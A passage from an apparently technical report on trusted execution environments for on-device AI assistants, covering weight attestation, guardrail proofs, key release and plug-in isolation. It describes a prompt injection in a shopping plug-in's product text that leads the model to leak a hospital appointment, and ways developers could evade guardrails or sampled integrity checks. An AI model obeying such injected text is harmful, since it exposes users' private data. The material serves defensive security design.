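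Supporters compare TEEs with ordinary chatbots, where many people send private questions that the operators can read. The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that Meta's Incognito Chat, announced in May 2026, is better because its design protects users, not just a contract. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, adds that people lose something when they don't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* points out that even Signal, a messaging service known for its privacy, uses TEEs to find out which of a user's contacts have accounts. Trail of Bits also concluded that TEEs can support private AI features, but only if developers get many details right.

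This reply works well for conversations with a chatbot, where a TEE replaces a server that the company can read. It is less convincing for messages between friends. These are already end-to-end encrypted, so sending them to a TEE adds hardware and software that could fail. One friend might also use the feature without the other's agreement. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says the features must be optional and people must be able to block their use in sensitive chats. Everyone in a chat needs to know about that setting for it to protect them.

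The objection applies less to an assistant that runs on the phone, because the messages stay there. The EFF still wants AI built into a device's operating system to get the user's consent before it can read encrypted conversations.

### What people understand about TEEs

In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested how well non-experts understand these protections. They collected 36 existing explanations of TEEs and used the common themes to write 12 short ones. The new explanations varied in how they introduced TEEs, whether they used technical language, and whether they named a specific threat that a TEE prevents.

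The researchers ran two online surveys of US adults, with 469 and 497 participants. Everyone considered a medical study and a smart home device that would store their personal data in the cloud. In the first survey, each person read one of the 12 explanations and answered ten true-or-false questions.

Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about what a TEE can do, but only 71.5% of those about its limitations. Guessing would give 50%. Limitations may be harder to understand, but the explanations also contained most of the answers about capabilities, while participants had to work out the limitations themselves. Using non-technical language and describing specific threats helped with some questions.

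McCall and colleagues found that better explanations had little effect on people's willingness to take part in the study or buy the device. Across the scenarios, 20 to 22.4% were definitely willing and 50.4 to 55.7% might be. Between 24 and 28.3% thought their data would be completely safe. The second survey added a page of common questions and answers, and included a group that got no explanation. Again, there was little effect on willingness or on how safe people felt.

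The study left out smartphones, because most Americans already use one, and its scenarios were hypothetical. It still suggests that an assistant shouldn't just tell users that a TEE protects their data. About a quarter of the participants thought their data would be completely safe, though no attestation can prove that. Participants did well when the text gave them the answer directly, so an assistant should state the main limitations in plain words.

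### Which claims the evidence supports

The table applies to the calendar's certificate on an Android phone. It assumes that the server has checked every signature and field and that the cryptography is sound.

| Claim | Status | Assumptions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| A key that leads back to the trusted root signed this statement | Shown | |
| The signature was made in answer to this challenge | Shown | |
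| The machine loaded packages with these hashes | Shown under named assumptions | Nobody has stolen or falsely certified a key, and the firmware, hypervisor and RKP VM work correctly |
| The machine started with its debugging features off | Shown under named assumptions | The same assumptions |
| The host cannot read the calendar's memory | Shown under named assumptions | The hypervisor, firmware and control over DMA have no exploitable flaw |
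| The program matches its published source code | Shown under named assumptions | Somebody independent has reproduced the build |
| The user has a version that is open to public inspection | Shown under named assumptions | The hash is in a public log, and witnesses check the log |
| The calendar is still running unaltered | Not shown | The hashes date from when it started |
| The calendar has no serious flaws | Not shown | A hash identifies code but doesn't assess it |
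| The stored appointments are the latest ones | Not shown | The host can restore older blocks |
| The phone's owner cannot extract a secret such as the model's weights | Not shown | The certificate doesn't measure resistance to physical attack |
| The user's data is safe | Not shown | This needs every premise listed at the start, and a connection that leads to the right machine |

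## Proving which model and which safeguards ran

A certificate for a phone's inference service lists the packages that its virtual machine loaded, but those packages may contain only the program that runs the model. The weights usually arrive in a separate file because they take up several gigabytes and are updated on a different schedule from the code. If the host replaces that file, the service's code hash stays the same.

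Google's Gemini Nano can change while the apps that use it stay the same. AICore, the Android service that runs it, updates the model in the background. Bhatia, in *Google finally explains why the AICore app is eating up your storage*, reports that AICore keeps the old and new versions for up to three days, and that some users found it taking up as much as 11 GB. Android Authority quotes Google's explanation that this lets a phone return to the old version immediately if the update fails. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, promise developers that code written for Gemma 4 will work automatically on phones with Gemini Nano 4.

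Files other than the main weights file also affect the model's answers. A tokenizer turns text into the numbers the model processes, and an adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. Checking only the main weights file would miss a change to either. The service may also pass the weights to a GPU outside the protected machine, where a compromised driver could alter them after the check.

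### Hashing the weights

The simplest remedy is for the inference service to hash the weights itself and sign the result with its attested key. A verifier that recognises the service's code can then trust the reported hash. The service must copy the weights into protected memory before hashing them. If it hashed the file in the host's storage and read it again later, the host could swap the file in between.

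How long this takes depends on the processor. *pi5*, a set of benchmark results for the Raspberry Pi 5, gives a SHA-256 speed of 2.48 GB per second on a chip with four Cortex-A76 cores. Assuming that this figure used all four cores, that the storage can keep up and that the virtual machine adds no delay, a 4 GB model would take:

4 GB ÷ 2.48 GB per second ≈ 1.6 seconds

An ordinary SHA-256 hash of the whole file has to run on one core, because each step needs the result of the one before. At a quarter of the speed, that would take about 6.5 seconds. Server measurements in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) support the slower estimate. Hashing took about 27 seconds for a 15 GB model and 16 seconds for an 8 GB one, equivalent to 7 to 8 seconds for 4 GB. Most users would accept that delay when the assistant starts, but not before every question.

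The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes a way to spread out the work of checking a file. The feature builds a hash tree over the file once, then checks each block as the system reads it. With 4 KB blocks and SHA-256, each block of the tree holds 128 hashes, so a 4 GB model needs three levels of tree blocks, about 31 MB in total. Checking a block of weights takes at most four hashes: one for the block itself and one at each level above it. If the block has been altered, the read fails. A program can get the file's overall hash almost instantly, whatever the file's size.

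The protected machine's kernel has to make these checks, because a compromised host could skip them. The service also has to compare the overall hash with the one it expects, or the host could substitute a different file with its own valid hash tree. An older model with a known weakness would pass a check of the supplier's signature alone.

Neither method covers weights that go straight from storage to a GPU without passing through the main processor. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) covers this case by hashing the weights on the GPU once they arrive, up to 269 times as fast as the CPU-based system it was compared with. It can also hash each layer separately to show which parts of a model someone has retrained. But it runs on Nvidia GPUs and assumes that whoever operates the check is honest. That assumption fails on a phone whose GPU driver belongs to the host if an attacker takes over the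 host.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) suggests checking shared layers only once, rather than once per model. Its example is a company with 10,000 models, but the idea would also suit a phone that uses one base model with several adapters.

### AttestLLM

Phone makers have a commercial reason to check which model is running, because a reseller could replace a model that the maker spent heavily to tune for its hardware. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets only the maker's own models run. The model stays on the host, and a protected virtual machine inspects samples of it.

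AttestLLM looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the maker adds to every layer before selling the phone:

1. The maker chooses a secret string of bits for each layer, 20 bits long on average. Layers that affect quality most get fewer bits.
2. It runs 64 sample texts through the model and records what goes into each layer.
3. It adjusts the layer's weights slightly until a secret matrix converts the layer's output into the chosen bits.
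4. It compresses the weights to 8 or 4 bits each, then adjusts them again because compression disturbs the watermark.

If *M* is the original layer, *M*′ the adjusted one, *A* the recorded input, *W* the secret matrix and *B* the chosen bits, the adjustment makes this quantity as small as possible:

|*W*(*M*′(*A*)) − *B*| + α‖*M*′ − *M*‖²

The first term measures errors in the watermark. The second measures how far the weights have moved, and α sets how much that counts.

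On the phone, a timer in the protected machine starts a check every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The protected code copies a few randomly chosen layers into its own memory, feeds them the recorded inputs and reads out the bits. If any bit is wrong, the code stops the model and resets the device.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the watermark works but not the secret values. They also assume that the operating system is trustworthy, which excludes from their threat model the compromised host that most of Android's protections are meant to withstand. An attacker who controlled the kernel could keep a genuine copy of the model for inspections and run a different one. The hypervisor monitors the model's memory pages to prevent this, but it relies on the operating system to identify those pages.

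The researchers tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion parameters. An eight-core Arm board with 16 GB of memory, running Android 13 and pKVM, stood in for the phone. Every layer of the watermarked models passed, and no layer of the unmarked versions did. The watermark changed each model's average accuracy on four standard tests by less than half a percentage point. The table shows the average overhead per token, compared with running the model unchecked.

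| Extra cost per token | 4-bit models | 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| AttestLLM, time | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| AttestLLM, energy | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Whole model in protected memory, time | 472.8% | 626.3% |
| Whole model in protected memory, energy | 87.8% | 247.2% |

The last two rows describe an older method that moves the model through a small secure memory piece by piece. Newer designs such as TZ-LLM add far less delay, although their tests used different hardware.

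To test replacement, Zhang and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When they changed all 32 layers, every layer failed. When they changed four, those four failed and the rest passed, so detection depended on the protected code happening to pick one of them. If an attacker changes *t* of *L* layers and each check samples *k*, the chance of escaping *r* checks is:

(C(*L* − *t*, *k*) ÷ C(*L*, *k*))<sup>*r*</sup>

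C(*L*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* layers from *L*. If each check samples four layers, an attacker who changed four of a model's 32 layers has about a 0.35% chance of escaping detection in ten checks. An attacker who changed only one layer of a 36-layer model has about a 31% chance of escaping ten checks and a 0.3% chance of escaping 50.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test forgery. They argue that it would be impractical because the attacker would need the secret matrix and bits and would have to find the weights in shuffled memory. That argument holds only if the matrix and bits stay secret, since someone who extracted them from a phone could embed the same watermark in another model.

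The paper also doesn't compare the watermark with an ordinary hash. The protected code already has an exact copy of each sampled layer, so it could hash the copy and compare the result with a stored value. This would detect any change to the layer without altering the weights or needing a secret matrix. A hash therefore seems better for checking what is on the phone, though a watermark may help a maker recognise a stolen model elsewhere.

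### Linking a model to an answer

A user may want evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer. PAL\*M provides this on a server with Intel's protected virtual machines and an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that can attest its own configuration. In simplified form, the evidence for one answer is:

*evidence* = Sign(attestation key, challenge ‖ H(question) ‖ H(weights) ‖ H(tokenizer) ‖ H(answer) ‖ measurements)

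For a conversation, the evidence also includes a hash of the earlier questions and answers, since they affect the next reply. With an 8-billion-parameter model, producing the evidence raised the time for a single question from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the server had to hash the weights. In a session of 50 questions, the server hashed the weights only once, so the total time rose by only 29 seconds, from 227 to 256. An assistant on a phone could save time in the same way, but it would need a GPU with similar protections or have to run the model on the main processor.

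The hash is useful only to someone who knows what it stands for. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows this problem in zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A company can declare a large model but fill it with zeros and other simple patterns, so that answering a question takes only as much computation as a much smaller model would need. Every proof remains valid, because the customer sees only the model's published structure and a cryptographic commitment to its weights. A customer with only an attested hash of secret weights could be cheated in the same way, unless someone they trusted had tested those weights.

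### Proof-of-Guardrail

Many agents also have a guardrail, a program that checks their inputs, actions or answers and blocks any that break its rules. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address the risk that a developer advertises a guardrail but doesn't run it. Their system works as follows:

1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program. Everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through the wrapper.
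2. A trusted execution environment measures the wrapper as it starts.
3. The developer loads the agent into the wrapper. Nothing measures the agent, so its prompts can stay private.
4. When the agent answers, the wrapper obtains signed evidence that contains its own measurement and a hash of the question and answer.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the published wrapper and recalculates the hash.

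Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They tried altering the guardrail's code, the evidence and the answer, and the user's check caught all 210 attempts. Answers took 25 to 38% longer to generate than on an ordinary server, and the guardrails took 28 to 30% longer to run. These percentages are rough because response times varied widely between questions. Producing the evidence added about 0.1 seconds. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one that could run the same agent.

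The proof covers less than a user might expect. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the wrapper called it through an outside company's service. The evidence therefore shows which service the wrapper was written to call, but not which weights that service used. In the version for chat apps, the evidence also leaves out the question, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine "yes" to a harmless question as the answer to a different one.

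The right guardrail can run and still make mistakes. In the tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also practise against a copy until they find wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that tricks its guardrail, then presents a valid proof alongside misleading advice. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

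The unmeasured agent might also exploit a bug in the wrapper or run commands that switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, with no executable code. They want researchers to agree on which guardrails are good enough, since few users could judge for themselves.

### Releasing a model's key

The owner of a valuable model can use attestation to decide which devices may decrypt it. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how this works on servers. On a phone, the steps would be:

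1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and lets anybody download the file.
2. The owner gives the decryption key to a key broker, with a policy that lists the acceptable code. The broker is a server that runs in a protected machine of its own.
3. The phone's inference service sends the broker its attestation evidence.
4. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the broker encrypts the key so that only that service can read it, and sends it.
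5. The service decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The evidence has to identify the particular program that will use the key. Confidential AI found that two programs on the same protected server had identical evidence, because the processor had measured only the software present when the server started. Either program could have obtained the other's secrets, so the company had to add a separate identity for each program.

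Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends that the broker also check where the weights, tool descriptions and search indexes came from. Otherwise an approved service could load a tampered model. Microsoft's advice covers factories and hospitals as well as personal devices, but the problem is the same wherever the customer owns the hardware.

Until the broker releases the key, a thief who copies the file gets only encrypted data. After that, the weights are unencrypted in the phone's memory, and their safety depends on everything that can access that memory.

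| Attack after release | Does the design protect the weights? |
|---|---|
| The host copies the stored file | Yes, if the service never writes the key or decrypted weights to ordinary storage |
| The host tries to read the service's memory | Yes, as long as the isolation holds |
| A compromised driver makes the GPU copy the weights | Only if the protection covers the GPU |
| An attacker exploits a bug in the approved service | No |
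| The phone's owner extracts the weights from the chip | No |
| A customer trains a new model on the old one's answers | No |

Microsoft suggests treating key release as a lease that expires unless the device supplies fresh evidence. This limits how long a device can keep using the model after its software becomes unacceptable, but it cannot recover weights that somebody has already copied. The lease also depends on the service deleting the key on time, which is hard without a reliable clock.

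Offline use makes this harder. The service could encrypt the model's key with its own sealing key and store it, which would let it start without contacting the broker, but the owner could not withdraw access until the phone reconnected. Microsoft advises delaying risky operations when the device cannot produce acceptable evidence. An assistant that follows this advice may not work offline, such as on a plane.

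### A genuine model can still misbehave

Attestation can support some claims about a model's behaviour. PAL\*M can also run a standard test inside the protected machine and sign the score together with the hash of the weights. A user who later receives an answer with the same hash knows that the same model achieved that score. Producing this evidence accounted for at most about 11% of the total time when the test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. But the score measures performance only on the questions in the test, and a model that does well on them may still reveal a private appointment.

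A model's behaviour also depends on what it reads. Microsoft points out that a signature on a document shows where the document came from, but not whether it is safe for a model to read. Microsoft recommends treating the model's output as a suggestion and having a separate program with fixed rules decide which actions to allow. Attestation can show that this program is running, but an action the rules permit may still do harm.

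Suppose the shopping plug-in returns a product description containing an instruction to include the user's other appointments in the order. The approved model, running in the approved service, might follow the instruction and send the shop the date of her hospital visit. Every hash would still match, and the evidence would correctly show which model ran.

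## How plug-ins are separated inside one protected environment

A malicious shopping plug-in could try to learn about the hospital visit by reading the calendar plug-in's memory or files directly, without tricking the model. How hard this is depends on whether the two plug-ins run in separate protected virtual machines or share one.

### One machine or many

If the shop and calendar plug-ins share a virtual machine, the shop only has to break the kernel inside it to reach the calendar, whereas it would have to break pKVM if each had its own machine. Microdroid uses Android's generic Linux kernel, according to the Android Open Source Project, so plug-ins that share a machine depend on the kind of large kernel that pKVM was meant to guard against. This kernel is still harder to attack than the host's, because it drives only a few virtual devices and normally lacks the manufacturers' additions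 that Maar exploited.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a user has 20 plug-ins, attackers have a 1% chance of taking over each one in a year, and one takeover in ten also breaks the kernel. With separate machines, the expected number of plug-ins that lose their data is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year. In a shared machine, a broken kernel exposes all 20:

P(broken kernel) = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.02

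expected losses ≈ 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0.18 ≈ 0.57

The 0.18 is the average number of takeovers in a year when the kernel is not compromised. Sharing nearly triples the expected loss, and most of that comes from rare years in which everything leaks at once.

The main argument for sharing is that it saves memory. In the Android Open Source Project's *testMinimumRequiredRAM*, the least memory Microdroid ran in was 42, apparently in megabytes, for a protected machine and 35 for an unprotected one. Twenty protected machines would therefore need at least 840 MB before the plug-ins stored anything, about a tenth of the memory in an 8 GB phone. Each machine also took about 2.8 seconds to start in Kuhne and colleagues' tests of Android's existing design.

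The effect on battery life is harder to estimate. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) counted the instructions that supervising software executed while a model produced one result. The count was 14.8 million for an ordinary virtual machine and 63.15 million for one in Arm's realm world, where most of the instructions ran in the Realm Management Monitor. This suggests that protection uses extra energy, but the test didn't compare one protected machine with several, and pKVM works differently from Arm's realm world.

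A phone could not hold a separate language model for each plug-in, since twenty copies of a 4 GB model would take up 80 GB. Plug-ins in separate virtual machines would therefore still share an inference service. Even one protected model can take memory that other apps need. *FlexServe* (2026) addresses this in TrustZone with protected memory that Android can allocate and reclaim efficiently but cannot read. On average, it produced the first piece of an answer 2.44 times faster than an optimized TrustZone design.

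Separate machines also have a limitation that better hardware wouldn't remove. *Tyche* (2025), a paper on isolation in cloud computing, points out that two protected environments can attest each other and encrypt their messages, but neither can control what the other does with the data it receives.

| | One machine per plug-in | One shared machine |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier between plug-ins | Hypervisor | Kernel inside the machine |
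| Minimum memory for 20 plug-ins, excluding their own needs | About 840 MB | About 42 MB |
| Start-up | Once for each plug-in | Once for all |
| Messages between plug-ins | Encrypted and carried by the host | Passed inside the machine |
| Effect of a machine crash | One plug-in stops | Every plug-in stops |
| What the certificate identifies | The operating system and one plug-in | The operating system and everything loaded with it |

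### Google's AISeal

Google chose a shared machine for AISeal, which Ang and Jiang announced on 7 October 2026. They call it a vault and say sharing saves memory and battery life. The vault can hold databases, an inference service and agents, and internal access controls are meant to let these work together without exposing raw data. For example, an agent could query the database and have the model summarise the user's schedule inside the vault. Outbound controls are then meant to release only the final answer to Android.

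Only part of this is in use. The model in the schedule example would run through AICore, an integration Ang and Jiang describe as future work.

| Part of AISeal | Status in the announcement | Public technical detail |
|---|---|---|
| Protected virtual machine | Existing Android technology | Extensive documentation and source code |
| Database | In use, with AppSearch as the reference version | Source code for an isolated AppSearch service |
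| Phone makers' own databases | Supported | Announcement only |
| Inference through AICore | Planned | Announcement only |
| Agents | Part of the design, with no date | Announcement only |
| Controls between tenants | Part of the design | General access rules in Microdroid, but no published policy for AISeal's tenants |
| Outbound controls | Part of the design | Announcement only |

AppSearch is Android's search engine for data on the phone, and its source code shows the database moving into a virtual machine well before the announcement. In April 2025, Braviak (*AppSearch/IsolatedStorageService*, 2025) set isolated storage to be on by default, although a separate feature flag still controlled it. The next month, Saveliev (*Switch AppSearchUserInstance to isolated storage and delete prior icing*, 2025) moved users' data there. That August, developers raised the machine's memory from 73 to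 79 MB after usage in debug mode peaked at 90 MB (Android Open Source Project, *isolated_storage_service*, 2025). The project also added a permission that lets only the system connect to the service. These changes don't mention AISeal, but they appear to be its foundation.

The announced tenants don't include third-party plug-ins. The calendar and the shop would presumably remain ordinary apps, with copies of some of their data in the vault's index. An attacker who took over Android couldn't read the hospital appointment in the index, but could still read it in the calendar app. AISeal would protect the calendar's own copy only if Google let the calendar run inside the vault.

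Outbound controls have to run inside the vault, because pKVM doesn't inspect what a protected machine shares with the host. aospbooks' *Virtualization Framework*, a chapter of an online book about Android's source code, explains that the software in a protected machine is responsible for keeping sensitive data out of shared memory. Only the program that enforces the outbound rules should have access to that memory, because if the database or an agent could write there, it could bypass the rules.

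Even with perfect outbound controls, a compromised host could read the answer, because the host displays it. The host also passes on the user's questions, so it could send a request for a summary of her schedule that she never made. To prevent such forged requests, the vault would need to confirm that a request came from the user, for example through a fingerprint check that the host cannot forge.

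Android is also giving users a way to inspect data that leaves Private Compute Core, another protected area, which runs features such as Live Caption. *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 adds Private Compute Core data logging* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a test version that can log this data. Detailed logs cover up to 12 hours and limited logs up to three days, each capped at 100 MB. A similar log for AISeal would help researchers check Google's description, but it would reveal a leak only after the data had left.

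Almost all the public evidence about AISeal comes from Google. pKVM's SESIP certificate is independent, but it covers the barrier around the protected environment, not the barriers between plug-ins inside it. The barriers between plug-ins could use several techniques, alone or together.

### Processes and access rules

Android runs each ordinary app as a separate process with its own user identity, and a vault could do the same for plug-ins. Each process has its own page tables, so the shop has no address that leads to the calendar's memory. SELinux, a Linux security system that Microdroid already uses, controls access to files. It gives every process and file a label, and the kernel refuses any action that no rule allows. The calendar's rule might be:

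`allow calendar calendar_data:file { read write };`

The kernel stops the shop plug-in from reading or altering the calendar's files unless a similar rule allows it. This works even if the calendar's developer accidentally marks a file as readable by everyone, because plug-ins cannot change the rules.

The vault's designer would have to write these rules for several plug-ins. Islet's *How to Extend SELinux Policy for Arm CCA Realms in AOSP Microdroid* lists the labels Microdroid uses for the programs it hosts, including `microdroid_payload` and `microdroid_app`. Two plug-ins with the same label would have the same rights, so each needs its own label or some other mark that the rules can distinguish.

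Processes use few resources because they share one operating system, but a flaw in that system affects them all. Maar's attacks began in an ordinary app that was subject to both kinds of separation. A filter that blocks unnecessary requests to the kernel makes such attacks harder. For example, crosvm, the program that supplies virtual devices to Android's virtual machines, runs each device in its own process and allows that process only the kernel requests it needs, according to aospbooks.

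Running plug-ins as threads of a single process would add even less overhead, but threads normally share all their memory. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) warns that without extra isolation, a compromised thread could interfere with the others and turn a small breach into a large one.

### WebAssembly

A developer can also compile a plug-in to WebAssembly, a program format used in web browsers. A program called a runtime gives the plug-in a block of memory, and every address in the plug-in's code is an offset from the start of that block. The runtime stops the plug-in if an offset goes past the end of the block, so the shop plug-in cannot access the calendar plug-in's memory. A plug-in can also call only the outside functions that the runtime provides, so it cannot write to a file unless the runtime provides a function for that.

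This protection can make code slower. In a 2019 study by Jangda and colleagues, programs compiled to WebAssembly took on average 45% longer than native code in Firefox and 55% longer in Chrome. Compilers have improved since then. The slowdown would probably matter less for a plug-in that mostly looks up appointments than for one that edits photographs.

Microdroid's security policy stops programs from running data as code. This would block many fast WebAssembly runtimes, which translate WebAssembly into machine code while the program loads. The vault's supplier could translate each plug-in before signing its package, or use a slower interpreter that produces no machine code.

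The runtime and its compiler are part of the trusted computing base, and both can have bugs. In 2023 the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, fixed a compiler bug that let a program read and write memory outside its block. The bug affected x86 processors but not the Arm chips in most phones. If each WebAssembly plug-in had run in its own process, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to reach other plug-ins.

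### Memory tags

Some Arm processors can attach a four-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory. A pointer, the value a program uses to refer to a memory location, also carries a tag, and the processor can stop the program if the two tags don't match. Storing the tags takes extra memory equal to about 3% of the memory they cover (4 bits for every 128), and checking them adds work for the processor.

Memory tags are good at catching mistakes. If a bug makes the calendar read past the end of one appointment, the next piece of memory will probably have a different tag. Tags are a weak barrier against a malicious plug-in in the same process, because it can change the tags on its own pointers and can guess the right one from only 16 possible values. TikTag, an attack demonstrated in 2024, learns tags through speculative execution, in which the processor runs ahead on a guess about what the program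 will do next. It found a tag more than 95% of the time in under four seconds. Tags are therefore better suited to the vault's own code, where they can catch bugs before a plug-in exploits them.

### Enclaves inside the machine

Researchers have put smaller protected environments inside protected virtual machines on servers, so that tenants don't have to rely on the kernel they share. *EnclaveX* (2026) runs unmodified machine-learning programs this way and protects them from administrators with access to the surrounding virtual machine. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) applies the idea to Intel's enclaves. These designs stop tenants from reading or altering each other's memory, but they depend on server technology that phones lack.

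In *Complementing Confidential Computing Environment for Applications on Arm CCA*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose SHELTER, a system for Arm chips that gives different processor cores different granule protection tables. The tables make the calendar's pages accessible only on the core that runs the calendar. The firmware at EL3 controls the tables, so even a compromised hypervisor cannot expose the appointments.

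SHELTER added no more than 15% to the running time of realistic programs. No chip with the necessary features was on sale, so the researchers measured running time on an older Arm board and checked the protection on an emulator. They also found that an attacker on another core might bypass the protection by using a table entry meant for the calendar, because cores can share recently used entries. SHELTER manages which cores run protected apps to prevent this.

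SHELTER runs protected apps alongside Android rather than inside a virtual machine, so it would be an alternative to a shared vault. But it puts more code at the phone's highest privilege level, where a bug could expose everything.

### A storage key for each plug-in

Access rules protect files only while the kernel enforces them. If each plug-in's files are also encrypted with a separate key, a flaw that lets the shop plug-in open the calendar plug-in's files exposes only encrypted data. The vault can also permanently erase a plug-in's data by destroying its key.

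Android currently separates storage by virtual machine. OmniROM's copy of Android's compatibility tests includes a test that checks that one virtual machine cannot open another's encrypted storage. Within each virtual machine, the Android Open Source Project's code library defines a single encrypted storage area, which all plug-ins would share.

Android's function for deriving keys from the sealing secret wouldn't separate tenants on its own, because a program chooses the identifier for its key. If the calendar asked for the key called "appointments", the shop could ask for the same one. A trusted program in the vault, here called the manager, would have to choose the identifiers:

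*K*<sub>calendar</sub> = KDF(*S*<sub>vault</sub>, calendar's signer ‖ calendar's package name)

*K*<sub>shop</sub> = KDF(*S*<sub>vault</sub>, shop's signer ‖ shop's package name)

*S*<sub>vault</sub> is the vault's sealing secret, which only the manager should be able to use. Including the signer prevents another company from getting the calendar's key by copying the calendar's name. Deriving a key takes very little time, but anyone who steals *S*<sub>vault</sub> can compute every key, which makes the manager a valuable target.

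Encryption alone doesn't stop the shop from damaging the calendar's files. An authentication code on each block lets the calendar detect changes, but not a return to an earlier valid version. Android can store a 32-byte secret that the host cannot roll back, so the manager could combine the latest state of every plug-in into one 32-byte SHA-256 hash and store it there. The manager would have to update the hash after each saved change. To update it less often, it could group several changes together, but a crash might then lose the most recent ones.

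Keys give little protection to a plug-in that is running, because an attacker who controls the vault's kernel can read them from memory.

### A broker for every call

The agent still needs the date of the party from the calendar. A broker, a small program that handles every call between components, can provide it without giving the agent access to the calendar's files.

Android already has parts of a broker on the host. aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control* describes how AppFunctions gives each call a fixed form, so software can check, for example, that a date field contains a date. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says Gemini can work only in the apps a user allows and should ask before buying anything. A compromised host could ignore these rules, which is a good reason to put the broker inside the vault.

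Suppose both plug-ins have moved into the vault, and the broker has the following rules.

| Caller | Function | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `calendar.search` | The user has made a request that needs it; the reply contains only a title and date |
| Agent | `shop.order` | The user has confirmed the order |
| Shop | `calendar.book_delivery` | The user has confirmed the order |
| Anyone | Anything else | Refuse |

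When the user asks for a present for her mother, the agent calls `calendar.search` for the birthday party. The broker gets the caller's identity from the vault's kernel, so the shop cannot pose as the agent by putting a false name in a message. The broker finds the first rule, checks that the user's request is still open and forwards the call. The calendar returns the whole entry, including the guest list, and the broker removes everything except the title and date.

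Next, the shop calls `calendar.search` for the word "hospital". No rule allows this, so the broker rejects the call without contacting the calendar. The shop gets the same error whether or not the calendar contains a matching appointment.

The shop then calls `calendar.update` to move the party to Friday so that it can try to sell express delivery. The broker refuses this call too. If the shop instead tries to write directly to the calendar's file, the write doesn't go through the broker, so the kernel's access rules have to stop it. If those rules fail, the authentication codes reveal the damage the next time the calendar reads the file.

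The broker adds a step to every call, and any mistake in its rules affects everyone. Its supplier should keep it small, as Google has tried to do with pKVM. The rules for confirmed orders also depend on how the user confirms. If the host draws the confirmation button, a compromised host can confirm an order without her.

### The confused deputy

Each rule can work as intended while the combination leaks data. Suppose `calendar.book_delivery` takes a date and the number of a calendar entry, and copies that entry's text into the delivery note. The calendar's developer meant this for an entry with the code for the user's front gate. The attack goes like this:

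1. The user confirms an order, so the shop may book a delivery.
2. The shop calls `calendar.book_delivery` with the number of the hospital appointment.
3. The broker finds a rule that allows the call.
4. The calendar reads its own entry, as it is entitled to do, and copies the text into the note.
5. The shop reads the note.

Security engineers call the calendar a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler that could write to a protected directory. A user told the compiler to save its output to a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

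A compromised host that asks AISeal to summarise the user's schedule would be using the same trick, with the whole vault as the deputy.

One remedy is to limit each call to the rights that everyone in the chain has:

allowed = rights(shop) ∩ rights(calendar)

This blocks the attack because the shop has no right to read calendar entries. It also blocks the gate code. A function that told the shop whether the user was free on Saturday would fail too, because the calendar has to read her appointments to answer.

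Capabilities are more flexible. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies something and grants permission to use it. When the user chooses the gate-code entry, the broker gives the shop a capability for that entry, which the shop passes to `calendar.book_delivery` in place of an entry number. The shop cannot make a capability for the hospital appointment, so it cannot call the function on that entry. Capabilities seem the better solution for plug-ins, but developers would have to redesign functions that accept ordinary names and numbers, and users would have to choose what to share more often.

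Neither remedy fully solves the problem when the deputy is a language model. The agent's prompt may contain both a legitimate capability for the hospital appointment and text from the shop, and the broker cannot determine which of them influenced the model's output.

### What a certificate shows about one tenant

If the calendar moves into a shared vault, its company's server can no longer rely on Android's certificate in the same way, because the certificate lists the packages but has only one key and doesn't show which package is using it. If every plug-in in the vault can sign with that key, the shop can pose as the calendar and ask the server for the user's appointments. A plug-in that the vault loads after start-up may not appear in the list. The list can also reveal to the calendar company which other plug-ins the user has.

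Each plug-in therefore needs its own attested key. The manager could create one by adding another stage to the DICE chain:

*A*<sub>calendar</sub> = KDF(*A*<sub>vault</sub>, H(calendar's code ‖ configuration ‖ signer ‖ mode))

The manager turns this secret into a key pair and certifies the public key, as at every other stage of the chain. The calendar receives its own secret but never *A*<sub>vault</sub>. AuthMgr already supports separate certificates for programs in one virtual machine, but only for connections to the trusted execution environment.

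An outside server could check the calendar as follows:

1. The server sends a challenge.
2. The manager obtains an Android certificate for a key that it alone controls.
3. The manager signs a statement with that key. The statement contains the challenge, the calendar's public key, its code hash, its signer and its version.
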